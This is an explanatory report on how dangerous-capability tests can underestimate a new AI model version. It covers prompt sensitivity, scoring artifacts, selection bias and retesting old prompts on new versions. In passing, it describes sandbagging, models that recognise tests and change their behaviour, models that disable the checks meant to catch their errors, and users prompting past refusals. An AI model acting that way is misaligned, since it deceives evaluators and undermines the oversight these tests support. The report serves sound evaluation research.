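# Elicitation fragility: how tests can underestimate what a new AI model version can do

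## What elicitation is and what a low test score can prove

Elicitation is the effort to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model show its full ability on a task by prompting it differently, giving it tools, letting it compute for longer or training it further. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which take in and produce text, and their performance depends a good deal on how the tester prompts them. A model may solve a problem it would otherwise fail if the tester adds a line telling it to work step by step. Good elicitation can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would, according to research mentioned in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models.

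Companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, and a low score is often used to argue that a model needs no further safeguards. That argument fails if the test suffered from *under-elicitation*, meaning its methods were too weak to show what the model can do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's test score and the score it would get with better elicitation. The gap can reopen with each new *model version* (any released or internal state of a model). A successor may differ in its training, its size or both, and a prompt that worked best for one version may not help the next, or may even lower its score.

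### From task to decision

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could carry out, or seriously help with, harms such as cyberattacks or weapons development. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, divides this kind of evaluation into four steps: choose a measure of the risk, build a stand-in task, elicit the model's ability on that task, and extrapolate from the result to the real danger.

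For example, evaluators who worry that a model could break into company networks can't test it on real companies, so they build copies of vulnerable systems in an isolated environment and hide a file in each. A tester then writes the *prompt*, the text that instructs the model, and usually places the model inside a *scaffold*, software that lets it use tools and act in many steps. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model finds the file, gives up or uses up its *token budget*, the amount of text it may read and write on one task, counted in word pieces called tokens. The score is the share of systems the model breaks into.

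Many tests are simpler than this. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe putting hundreds of questions to a model and scoring the answers automatically. In either format, the percentage means little without a comparison. On VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge, human experts scored 22% and the open model Qwen3-Coder scored about 26%, give or take 8 points, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The model's score matches the experts', though 26% on its own could look like a failing grade.

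The developer then compares the score with a *capability threshold*, a preset level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes developers' policies as nested if-then commitments. A developer may limit access to verified users if a model crosses a lower threshold and withhold it from the public if it crosses a high one, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The steps after elicitation rely on the score being correct, so a mistake in elicitation carries through to the decision.

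### The means of elicitation

The table lists the methods roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. The examples are invented, and all involve the same harmless task of finding the bug in a program.

| Means | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Plain question | Pastes in the program and asks where the fault is |
| Clearer instructions | Adds that there is exactly one fault and that the answer should be a line number |
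| *Few-shot prompting*: showing worked examples before the real question | Puts three other programs first, each with its fault marked |
| *Chain-of-thought prompting*: asking a model to reason in writing before it answers | Adds "Trace what each line does, then answer" |
| More reasoning by a *reasoning model*, one trained to reason at length before answering without being asked | Turns the effort setting from low to high |
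| Repeated attempts | Collects twenty answers and picks the best |
| Tools | Lets the model run the program and read the error messages |
| Scaffold | Feeds each failed repair back to the model, with the test results, until the budget runs out |
| Several copies of the model | Has one copy propose a fault and another criticise the proposal |
| *Fine-tuning*: further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards | Trains the model on 2,000 repaired programs, then tests it on new ones |

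Fine-tuning is hard to classify as elicitation, since training might teach a model something it could not do before. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, brings it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This distinction is sensible for studying how models work, but it matters less for assessing danger, because the absence of a capability protects no one if an attacker can add it in an afternoon.

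A tester who rewrites a prompt thirty times against the same questions may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The remedy is to base the final score on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in choosing prompts, scaffolds or training data. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, suggests as a starting point using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

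### One success and many failures

In a hypothetical case, a developer sets its threshold at 50% on a set of hacking tasks. The new model version scores 40% with last year's prompt, which worked well on the previous version, and the developer prepares to announce that the model is below the threshold. Then an engineer reads the failed attempts, notices that the new version keeps stopping to ask for permission, and rewrites the prompt. The model now scores 55% on held-out tasks.

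The model did not change between the two runs. The 40% score correctly measured its performance under the old prompt but underestimated what it can do by at least 15 points, and the threshold lay within that gap. The shortfall may be larger, since a third prompt might reach 65%. The developer can stop looking at 55% because it already knows enough to act, whereas the 40% score gave it no clear point at which to stop.

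Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success shows the model can do at least that much, but a failure sets no upper bound on its ability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a similar finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models: on certain multi-step tasks, changes in elicitation affected performance much more than changes of model version did.

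Successes need checking too. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time. It may also find the answer online or disable the check that would have caught its error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to search transcripts for such shortcuts. The claim that one success proves an ability is safest for tasks that can't be solved by luck or cheating, such as breaking into a sealed system. Even then, one success shows only that the model can succeed, not how often. For some dangers that is enough, because an attacker who can try a hundred times for a few dollars doesn't need a reliable model.

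A model can fail a test item for reasons other than a lack of ability. It may have produced a bad answer by chance, the question may have been ambiguous, or the scoring program may have misread a correct reply. A single failed item is therefore "an observation rather than a diagnosis" (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026). A *spurious failure* is a failed attempt caused by something easily fixed, such as a formatting error or a refusal, rather than by a lack of ability.

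In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate how many trials are needed to support a claim that a model lacks a capability. They treat the claim as a statistical test of whether the model's true success rate is below a stated limit, given the number of successes in a set of independent trials. A model that succeeds at rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of failing all *n* trials. If *p* is 1%, it takes 299 trials to bring that chance below 5%. They find that several widely cited evaluations ran too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

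But 299 failures in a row put an upper limit on the model's success rate only under that prompt and scaffold. If a bug cuts off the last line of the instructions, the model will fail whether it is tested 299 times or 299,000, and the statistics will look better as the failures add up. Repeating the test reduces sampling error but doesn't correct under-elicitation.

How much a failure should count for depends on whether the method would have found the ability had it been there, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes that exact. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a procedure draws out the harmful result from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Then *n* independent failures multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

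((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

Let *q*₁ be the chance that a model passes a test if it has the capability, and *q*₀ the chance that it passes if it doesn't. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, a single failure divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine, but if both are 0.9, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. If the chances of success on each prompt are one in a thousand with the capability and one in two thousand without it, failing all 520 prompts on a fixed list lowers the odds to 77% of their starting value.

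The same formula applies to whether a model has an ability. A model that lacks the ability never succeeds, so *q*₀ is zero, and each failure multiplies the odds that the ability is present by 1 − *q*₁. One failure cuts those odds by 90% if the method would bring out the ability nine times in ten, but by only 5% if it would do so one time in twenty, in which case the failure is hardly worth reporting.

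Nobody knows *q*₁ for a new model version, but testers can get some idea of it from a *password-locked model*, which researchers train to perform well only when the prompt contains a secret password. Because the researchers know what the model can do, they can check whether an elicitation method recovers the ability without the password. Redwood Research points out that such checks are limited because a model deliberately built to underperform may not resemble one that underperforms without being trained to.

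Kaur uses the formula to argue against dismissing clean results altogether. When harmful outputs are common enough that a test should have produced some, their absence is real evidence about how often the model does harm. At a harm rate of one in a hundred, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful output. But Kaur agrees that a clean run barely changes the odds that the model could produce a rare output under some procedure. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that failures never prove a ceiling, though some failures are evidence of one. A failure is decent evidence if it follows strong, varied elicitation that has worked on comparable models, but close to none if the test used last year's prompt.

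### Ability, willingness and default behaviour

A model can score low because it can't do the task, won't do it, or does it carelessly unless told to be careful.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model as having an ability if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. A model's propensities are what it tends to do. A model might know how to explain making a bioweapon but refuse to do so, and an evaluation that marks the refusal as a wrong answer reports unwillingness as inability. Ability and propensity vary almost independently across models. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality rating and its safety score.

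A model's willingness to do a task is also much easier to change than its ability. A user may find a prompt that gets past the refusal, and someone with a copy of the model may train it to stop refusing. For this reason, the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), says that evaluation teams should have the versions with the fewest safety measures, including, if one exists, a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request.

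*Sandbagging*, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is also a problem of willingness, though from the outside it looks like inability. Some models can already tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A transcript in which the model never mentions being tested doesn't show that it was unaware of the test, since it may have noticed without saying so.

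A model's default behaviour can lower its score even when the model is not reluctant to do the task. It may answer in two lines, skip checking its work or stop with most of its token budget unused, because short and cheap answers suit most customers. Sometimes an evaluator wants to measure this default behaviour. A company choosing a model for its help desk needs to know how the model usually performs, and a score from the best of fifty attempts would mislead it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that elicitation does not always aim for the upper limit of what a model can do, only for the level relevant to the question. When the question is whether a model is dangerous, its performance at default settings is seldom the relevant level.

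### What a claim about the ceiling must cover

The *capability ceiling* is the highest performance that the people or uses of concern could get from a model. Tests can estimate it but seldom prove it. A claim that the ceiling lies below a threshold depends on people and methods as well as the model, so it has to specify who might use the model, which version, with what access, skill, money and tools, and how long the claim is meant to hold. *Frontier Lag* describes a statement about capability that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A claim about the ceiling also has to account for differences between the stand-in tasks and the real ones, where a user may find approaches that the evaluators' tasks did not allow.

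Evaluators have several reasons to judge a model by what it can do after someone has improved it. The people of concern may be able to alter the model themselves, because its developer published it, because they stole it or because they work at the company. Even if nobody outside the company can alter it, a popular model has many users trying many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a limit on what one of them might discover. A developer could also game a test by adjusting the model to fail its particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to do when the evaluator actively works to raise the score. Because nobody can try every enhancement, evaluators may also add a *safety margin* to the measured score to allow for ability that the test did not reach.

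Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes for eliciting dangerous capabilities. One is "human-bounding" elicitation, which sets an upper limit on what human adversaries could get a model to do by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. A team of testers plays the adversary, and the limit holds if the team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. In Redwood's example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try.

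"Generalization-bounding" elicitation concerns the model's own behaviour. Inputs during real use might trigger dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the test, perhaps because the model was sandbagging. Comparing staff and skills cannot rule this out, so the developer has to construct a version of the model that behaves at least as badly as the real one might, and then argue that it has succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart make the related point that for misuse by people, evaluators need only consider what people can get the model to do, but a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester discovered.

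Redwood defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on a model's capability, which Barnett and Thiergart say no evaluation can do. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Redwood's bound depends on an argument that the stand-in for the adversary is at least as strong as the adversary, and it holds only while conditions don't change. When outsiders publish better scaffolds or training methods, the developer must test again. The developer can retest and respond while the model stays on its own servers. Once the model's weights are public, the adversary is in effect the whole research community over the years ahead, and Redwood doubts that any developer could build a stand-in for that.

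How much elicitation an evaluator should do therefore depends on the malicious actor being considered. According to the AI Security Institute, these actors differ in their technical skill at elicitation, the subject expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and the computing power available to them.

A novice uses the public product with its safeguards on and copies tricks from the internet. To test what a novice could do, the evaluator should put serious effort into prompting and use the tools that come with the product. Picking the best of twenty answers might even overstate the danger, since a novice may not recognise the best one.

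A skilled group can write its own scaffold, pay for a large token budget and have an expert read the output. Testing the model with a bare prompt proves very little about what such a group could do with it, so the evaluator needs custom software, long runs and prompts written by people who know the field.

Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or downloads weights that a developer has published can run the model without monitoring and fine-tune it on the task in question. When either is possible, the evaluator should fine-tune the model too. The thief could be a non-state attacker, which the European code's glossary describes as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to one million euros.

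The same code requires developers to match both the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk and the tools and scaffolds with which the model is expected to be used. Developers have begun to make similar promises, though often vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 75% on this criterion to one developer whose policy ties its elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in its threat models, and recommended more detail about those resources. Zhang proposes that, before testing begins, evaluators rate the imagined adversary on technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

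Even careful evaluators may fail to match the strongest actors' elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not nation-states, whose abilities are secret and so hard to estimate. Evaluators have one advantage because they can fine-tune the model and test versions without safety training, which outsiders cannot do unless the weights leak. Any claim that relies on this advantage therefore also assumes that the company keeps the weights secure.

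## Measuring how much wording, format and scoring move the result

When a new model version scores lower than expected, the tester first needs to know how much its score changes when only the prompt's wording, punctuation or layout changes. If the score varies by twenty points between prompts that ask for the same thing, a ten-point drop since the last version is weak evidence that the new one is less capable.

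### The early evidence

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen prompt formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The formats differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points.

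In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 of their 39 tasks, removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, and kept roughly 200 per task. For the other tasks, they used human-written paraphrases. They collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's score by an average of 28 points and raised the score of a larger model in the same family by 46. For 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders.

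Both studies tested models far weaker than today's and scored answers by rigid rules. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on many tasks. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities a model assigned to each permitted answer, but for GPT-3.5 they checked whether the output began with the expected text.

### How much of it was scoring

A scoring program that looks for "(B)" will mark a correct answer of "the second option" wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from such errors. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and compared the usual automatic scoring rules with a second model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's score under the automatic rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending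 on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

The automatic rule for multiple choice picks the option that the model rates as the most probable continuation of the prompt, instead of using a written answer. This can be a poor guide to the model's answer if it would have written a full sentence. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a model loses marks because an option's wording is unfamiliar, even though it has learned the fact. The paper proposes scoring several paraphrases of every option, including the wrong ones, and comparing the highest-scoring paraphrase of each.

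Fixed rules designed for the task can work well. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

They also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model's answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but it also means that whether the model answered correctly depended on the template for more than a quarter of the questions, and for 48% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The total score can stay the same while individual results change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. This matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation because an attacker may need the model to do only one particular task.

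### Measurements from 2026

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both now about a year old or more, alongside open models. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst type of paraphrase lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos, stray spaces and similar damage lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. These figures take the worst of several variants, so they partly reflect chance, and an evaluator who proofreads can avoid the typos.

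Other results point to less sensitivity. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models scored 97–99% on questions from the US law school admission test whether they received no extra prompt, an expert persona or a strict answer format. But scores this high have little room to vary, while a dangerous-capability score close to its threshold may be in the middle of the scale, where it has much more room to move.

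Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on individual questions in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They reworded the questions, kept only rewordings that other models judged equivalent, and tested more than twenty models, many of them small. For the median model, whether it answered correctly depended on the wording for 37% of general-knowledge questions and 20–24% of the questions in two mathematics sets and a tool-use set. Rigid answer matching can't explain all of this, because they used models to judge open-ended answers and checked mathematical answers for equivalence. Chance can't explain all of it either. In a smaller experiment, one model's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Averaging over wordings, however, hardly changed the overall ranking of models.

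*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still calls prompt sensitivity well documented, but the 45-point gap it cites between the best and worst prompts comes from Llama-2, a 2023 model. Such large swings in total scores now seem to come from weak models and rigid scoring. With careful scoring and clean prompts, a recent model's total on a question set usually moves by a few points, though many of its individual answers still change. None of these studies measured long agent tasks, such as breaking into a network, so testers can't assume that scores on such tasks are equally stable.

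### Running the test

The tester should write down the templates, the scoring rule and the planned comparisons before seeing any results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes registering such a plan in advance, so that readers can see later changes and the evaluator can't quietly report only the convenient runs.

Ten or twelve templates are a reasonable start, since Hua and colleagues found that twelve gave much the same variance and rankings as more than a hundred on one benchmark. Finding the best and worst formats takes more. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the gap between best and worst by at least five points in about 17% of tasks. They also found that small changes to a format don't lead steadily to better ones, so it makes sense to sample varied templates at random rather than only adjust the best one so far.

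The templates must not change the task. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, found that models scoring above 94% on multiple choice could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text. That gap reflects the difference between recognising an answer and producing one. A template that requires an immediate answer may also cut the model's reasoning short, and this effect needs a separate check.

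Testing more than one wording need not take more compute than an ordinary test. On all but their smallest benchmark, Faghih and colleagues found that two wordings on half the questions, which take the same compute as one normal run, estimated average performance about as precisely as the normal run estimated accuracy. Running one template several times is also worthwhile, because it shows how much the score moves when nothing has changed.

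The tester marks the content and format of each answer separately as right or wrong. The table shows invented results for five templates on the same 100 questions.

| Template | Correct under strict matching | Correct in content |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 52% | 54% |
| Options numbered, not lettered | 31% | 53% |
| Answer requested as a full sentence | 12% | 55% |
| Shorter instructions | 50% | 51% |
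| Instructions after the question | 49% | 57% |

Under strict matching, the mean score is 39% and the spread from worst to best is 40 points. When answers are judged on content, the mean is 54%, the spread is 6 points and the best score is 57%. A tester who saw only the strict scores would call this model highly sensitive to prompts, even though the scoring program caused most of the spread. Format errors are still worth reporting separately, because they matter to anyone who feeds the answers into other software.

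A model that judges content can introduce errors too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models grading robot behaviour changed their scores when the instructions were reworded, and that reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results from two judges, but those judges only had to compare a reply with a known correct answer. The tester should keep the judge's instructions fixed across templates and have a person grade a sample.

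### The luck in picking the best prompt

Suppose a tester writes twenty prompts, each of which would score 50% on an unlimited number of questions. On 100 questions, each prompt's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would therefore score about 50 + 1.87 × 5, or 59%, by luck. If the threshold were 55%, the developer would conclude that the model had crossed it, even though its true score with every prompt is 50%.

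But the errors are not independent, because all twenty prompts are tested on the same 100 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all twenty scores go up together. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits each candidate prompt's error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part can make the winning score too high or too low, but it doesn't affect which prompt wins. Luck affects that choice only through questions on which the prompts give different results.

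To put a number on this, let *p* be the chance that a prompt picked at random gets a particular question right, and let *v* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the questions. The best of twenty equally good prompts then beats their true accuracy by about

1.87 × √(*v* / 100).

If every prompt solves the same questions, *v* is zero, all twenty scores are identical and luck adds nothing. If the prompts' results are unrelated, *v* is 0.25 and the formula gives the original 9 points. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variation in the commercial models' results, and about half in most open models, to changes in the prompt. A quarter would make *v* about 0.06 and the lucky gain 4.7 points, while a half would make the gain 6.6 points. These shares include ordinary randomness because they ran each prompt only once, but that randomness belongs in this calculation because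 it can also make a prompt look good.

The same reasoning applies to the table, where five prompts give a multiplier of 1.16. At a share of one quarter, luck alone would put the best prompt about 2.9 points above the mean, so the last template's 3-point lead is no reason to think it is better.

When testers try many prompts, the best one can beat the original by luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, scoring each by its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points over the original, less than the 2.7 they would expect from luck. They estimated that baseline by redrawing the test questions thousands of times, using the same draw for every prompt. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that all the prompts counted as equal to the original, and recorded the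 largest gain left in each draw. A tester can calculate this baseline from existing results.

The bias is worst when a search keeps reusing a small set of questions. Hu and Tang let models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. When 16 questions were used for selection, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

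Scoring the chosen prompt once on held-out tasks removes this bias, though with 100 questions the score has a standard error of about 5 points. The score also tends to be slightly lower than the best prompt in the pool would get, because the tester may not have picked that prompt. If the tester sees a disappointing held-out score and tries another prompt, the held-out tasks become part of the search and the bias returns.

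When tasks are scarce, the tester can split them in many different ways, choose a prompt on one part of each split and score it on the other, then average the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this method. In its experiments, the winning prompt's score on the questions used to pick it was on average 1 to 3 points above the reference value. Luck explains only part of that gap, because the reference value weights a prompt that scores 40% only about a tenth more than one that scores 30%, so it is close to the average score of the shortlisted prompts. To estimate a ceiling, the tester should pick a single winner in each split, even though this makes the error bars less reliable when prompts are nearly tied.

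### The best prompt or the average one

Someone trying to misuse a model can test many prompts and keep the one that works, so an estimate of the capability ceiling should use the best prompt, scored on held-out tasks. An average can understate the ceiling because it includes prompts that a determined user would drop. In an extreme example from Mizrahi and colleagues, Falcon-7B scored 74% on a rhyming task with its best instruction and 17% on average. They tested each instruction on 100 items, so even with about 240 instructions, luck would raise the best score by only about 11 points if every instruction had a true score of 17%.

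The ceiling may be higher still, because an attacker can reword each task separately. Faghih and colleagues found that spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of repeating one wording, raised the share of questions with at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. Counting any success is fair if the attacker can recognise it, as when a system opens, but misleading on four-option questions, where five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time.

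A tester comparing models may want to use the mean score over a shared set of templates rather than the best score. The best score depends on how many prompts the tester tried on each model, and luck inflates it more for a model whose answers vary more from prompt to prompt. The mean avoids both problems and is less noisy, but it only shows which model does better with an ordinary prompt. To compare how much harm the models could do, the tester should search equally hard for a good prompt for each model, then compare the scores those prompts get on held-out data.

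## Testing old prompts again when a new model version arrives

Evaluators usually have a prompt left over from the previous model version, often one that somebody spent weeks improving. Comparing the two versions with that prompt favours the old one, even though only the model changes, because evaluators chose the prompt for how well it worked on the old version. If the new version scores lower, they can't tell whether it is less capable or the prompt suits it less well.

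### The four-score comparison

To separate these possibilities, the tester runs both versions with the old prompt and with a plain one that contains only the task and the required answer format. The old prompt's gain in each version is its score minus the plain prompt's score. The change in the gain, *D*, is a difference of differences:

*D* = (new version with old prompt − new version with plain prompt) − (old version with old prompt − old version with plain prompt).

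If the new version scores ten points better with either prompt, *D* is zero. A negative *D* means the old prompt adds less to the new version's score than to the old version's.

The tester should run the old version again rather than rely on last year's scores. If testers chose the old prompt by its scores on these same questions, the part of its recorded gain that came from luck would not carry over to the new version, so *D* would be negative even if nothing about the models had changed. Running all four combinations on held-out tasks avoids this. It also checks the test setup, because if the prompt no longer helps the version it was written for, the fault may lie in the scoring program or the settings.

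*D* is noisier than a single score because it combines four of them. If the four errors were independent, then with 100 questions and scores near 50%, *D* would have a standard error of 10 points, twice that of a single score. The true standard error is usually smaller because all four runs use the same questions. To estimate it, the tester can calculate *D* for each question, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the standard error of the average.

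### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number was prime, tested on 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. Another was to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) The researchers ran both tasks with and without an instruction to think step by step.

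| Task and model | March, plain | March, step by step | June, plain | June, step by step | *D* in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, GPT-4 | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% | −24.3 |
| Primes, GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 49.6% | 60.4% | 76.2% | +16.7 |
| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% | −53.4 |
| Happy numbers, GPT-3.5 | 32.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 48.2% | +22.2 |

For GPT-4 on primes, the calculation is (51.1 − 51.0) − (84.0 − 59.6) = 0.1 − 24.4 = −24.3. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the result is too large to be due to chance.

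The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its steps. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 on questions about primes, and from 2,164 to 10 on questions about happy numbers. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it tended to answer "No" before reasoning, so even correct reasoning came too late to change the answer, while in June it reasoned first.

Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the results showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost ability. Developers rarely repeat the expensive training that gives a model its abilities, but they often fine-tune it afterwards, which changes how it responds.

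They were responding to the paper's first version, in which all the test numbers were prime. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On primes alone, that switch looked like a collapse in accuracy. Neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. A typical March answer listed the possible divisors and then asserted, without dividing, that none of them divided the number.

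Chen and colleagues then added composites to their own test, and the March version still scored 84%. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because they drew the composites at random, and about two-thirds of the composites in their range are even or end in 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84% on their test. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to rule out such shortcuts. It's unclear whether the March version followed this rule, but its score doesn't show that it could test for primes.

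The happy-number result is harder to dismiss, because the March version tripled its score when it wrote out the steps. The June version might have done as well if it had also written them out, but neither team reports a prompt that got it to. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability. That is plausible for happy numbers, but nobody had shown it.

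The code results are better evidence that an unchanged test can hide an improvement. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started adding quotation marks around its code, probably for display, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March version still scored 52% and the June version scored 70%.

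### Five prompting techniques across three pairs of models

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) ran this kind of comparison on programming tasks. They asked three pairs of models, each with an older and a newer one, to write 218 Python functions drawn from real projects. They dropped 23 tasks for which some reply contained no usable code, leaving 195.

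They tested five techniques. The plain prompt gave only the task and the answer format. Few-shot prompting added two examples, and chain-of-thought prompting asked for a step-by-step explanation. Contrastive chain-of-thought prompting also showed the model two correct explanations and two wrong ones. An adapted "program-of-thought" prompt asked the model to express its reasoning in code. The table gives the average number of tasks solved with the plain prompt over three runs, and how many more or fewer were solved with each of the other techniques.

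| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Mistral-7B → Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (tasks solved) | 81.7 → 82.7 | 72.0 → 72.7 | 67.7 → 79.3 |
| Few-shot | +8.3 → +2.3 | −4.0 → +1.7 | +7.3 → +9.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | −1.0 → −1.7 | −2.3 → −1.0 | +6.7 → −3.0 |
| Contrastive chain-of-thought | +6.7 → +7.7 | −3.7 → +4.7 | +4.3 → +9.7 |
| Adapted program-of-thought | −6.0 → −2.7 | +0.3 → −1.3 | +5.3 → −3.3 |

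Few-shot prompting raised GPT-3.5's score by about 10% over its plain score and GPT-4o's by about 3%. Between the two Qwen models, its effect changed from a 6% loss to a 2% gain. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Mistral-7B's score by 10% and lowered Mistral-Large's by 4%.

Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have absorbed in training what these prompts used to add. If so, the plain prompt should have caught up with the few-shot prompt, but GPT-4o solved only one more task than GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt. The gain from few-shot prompting shrank mainly because GPT-4o solved 85 tasks with the few-shot prompt, down from 90 for GPT-3.5. A tester who used only that prompt would have ranked GPT-4o below its predecessor. Each model solved about 90 tasks with its best prompt, which was few-shot for GPT-3.5 and contrastive for GPT-4o.

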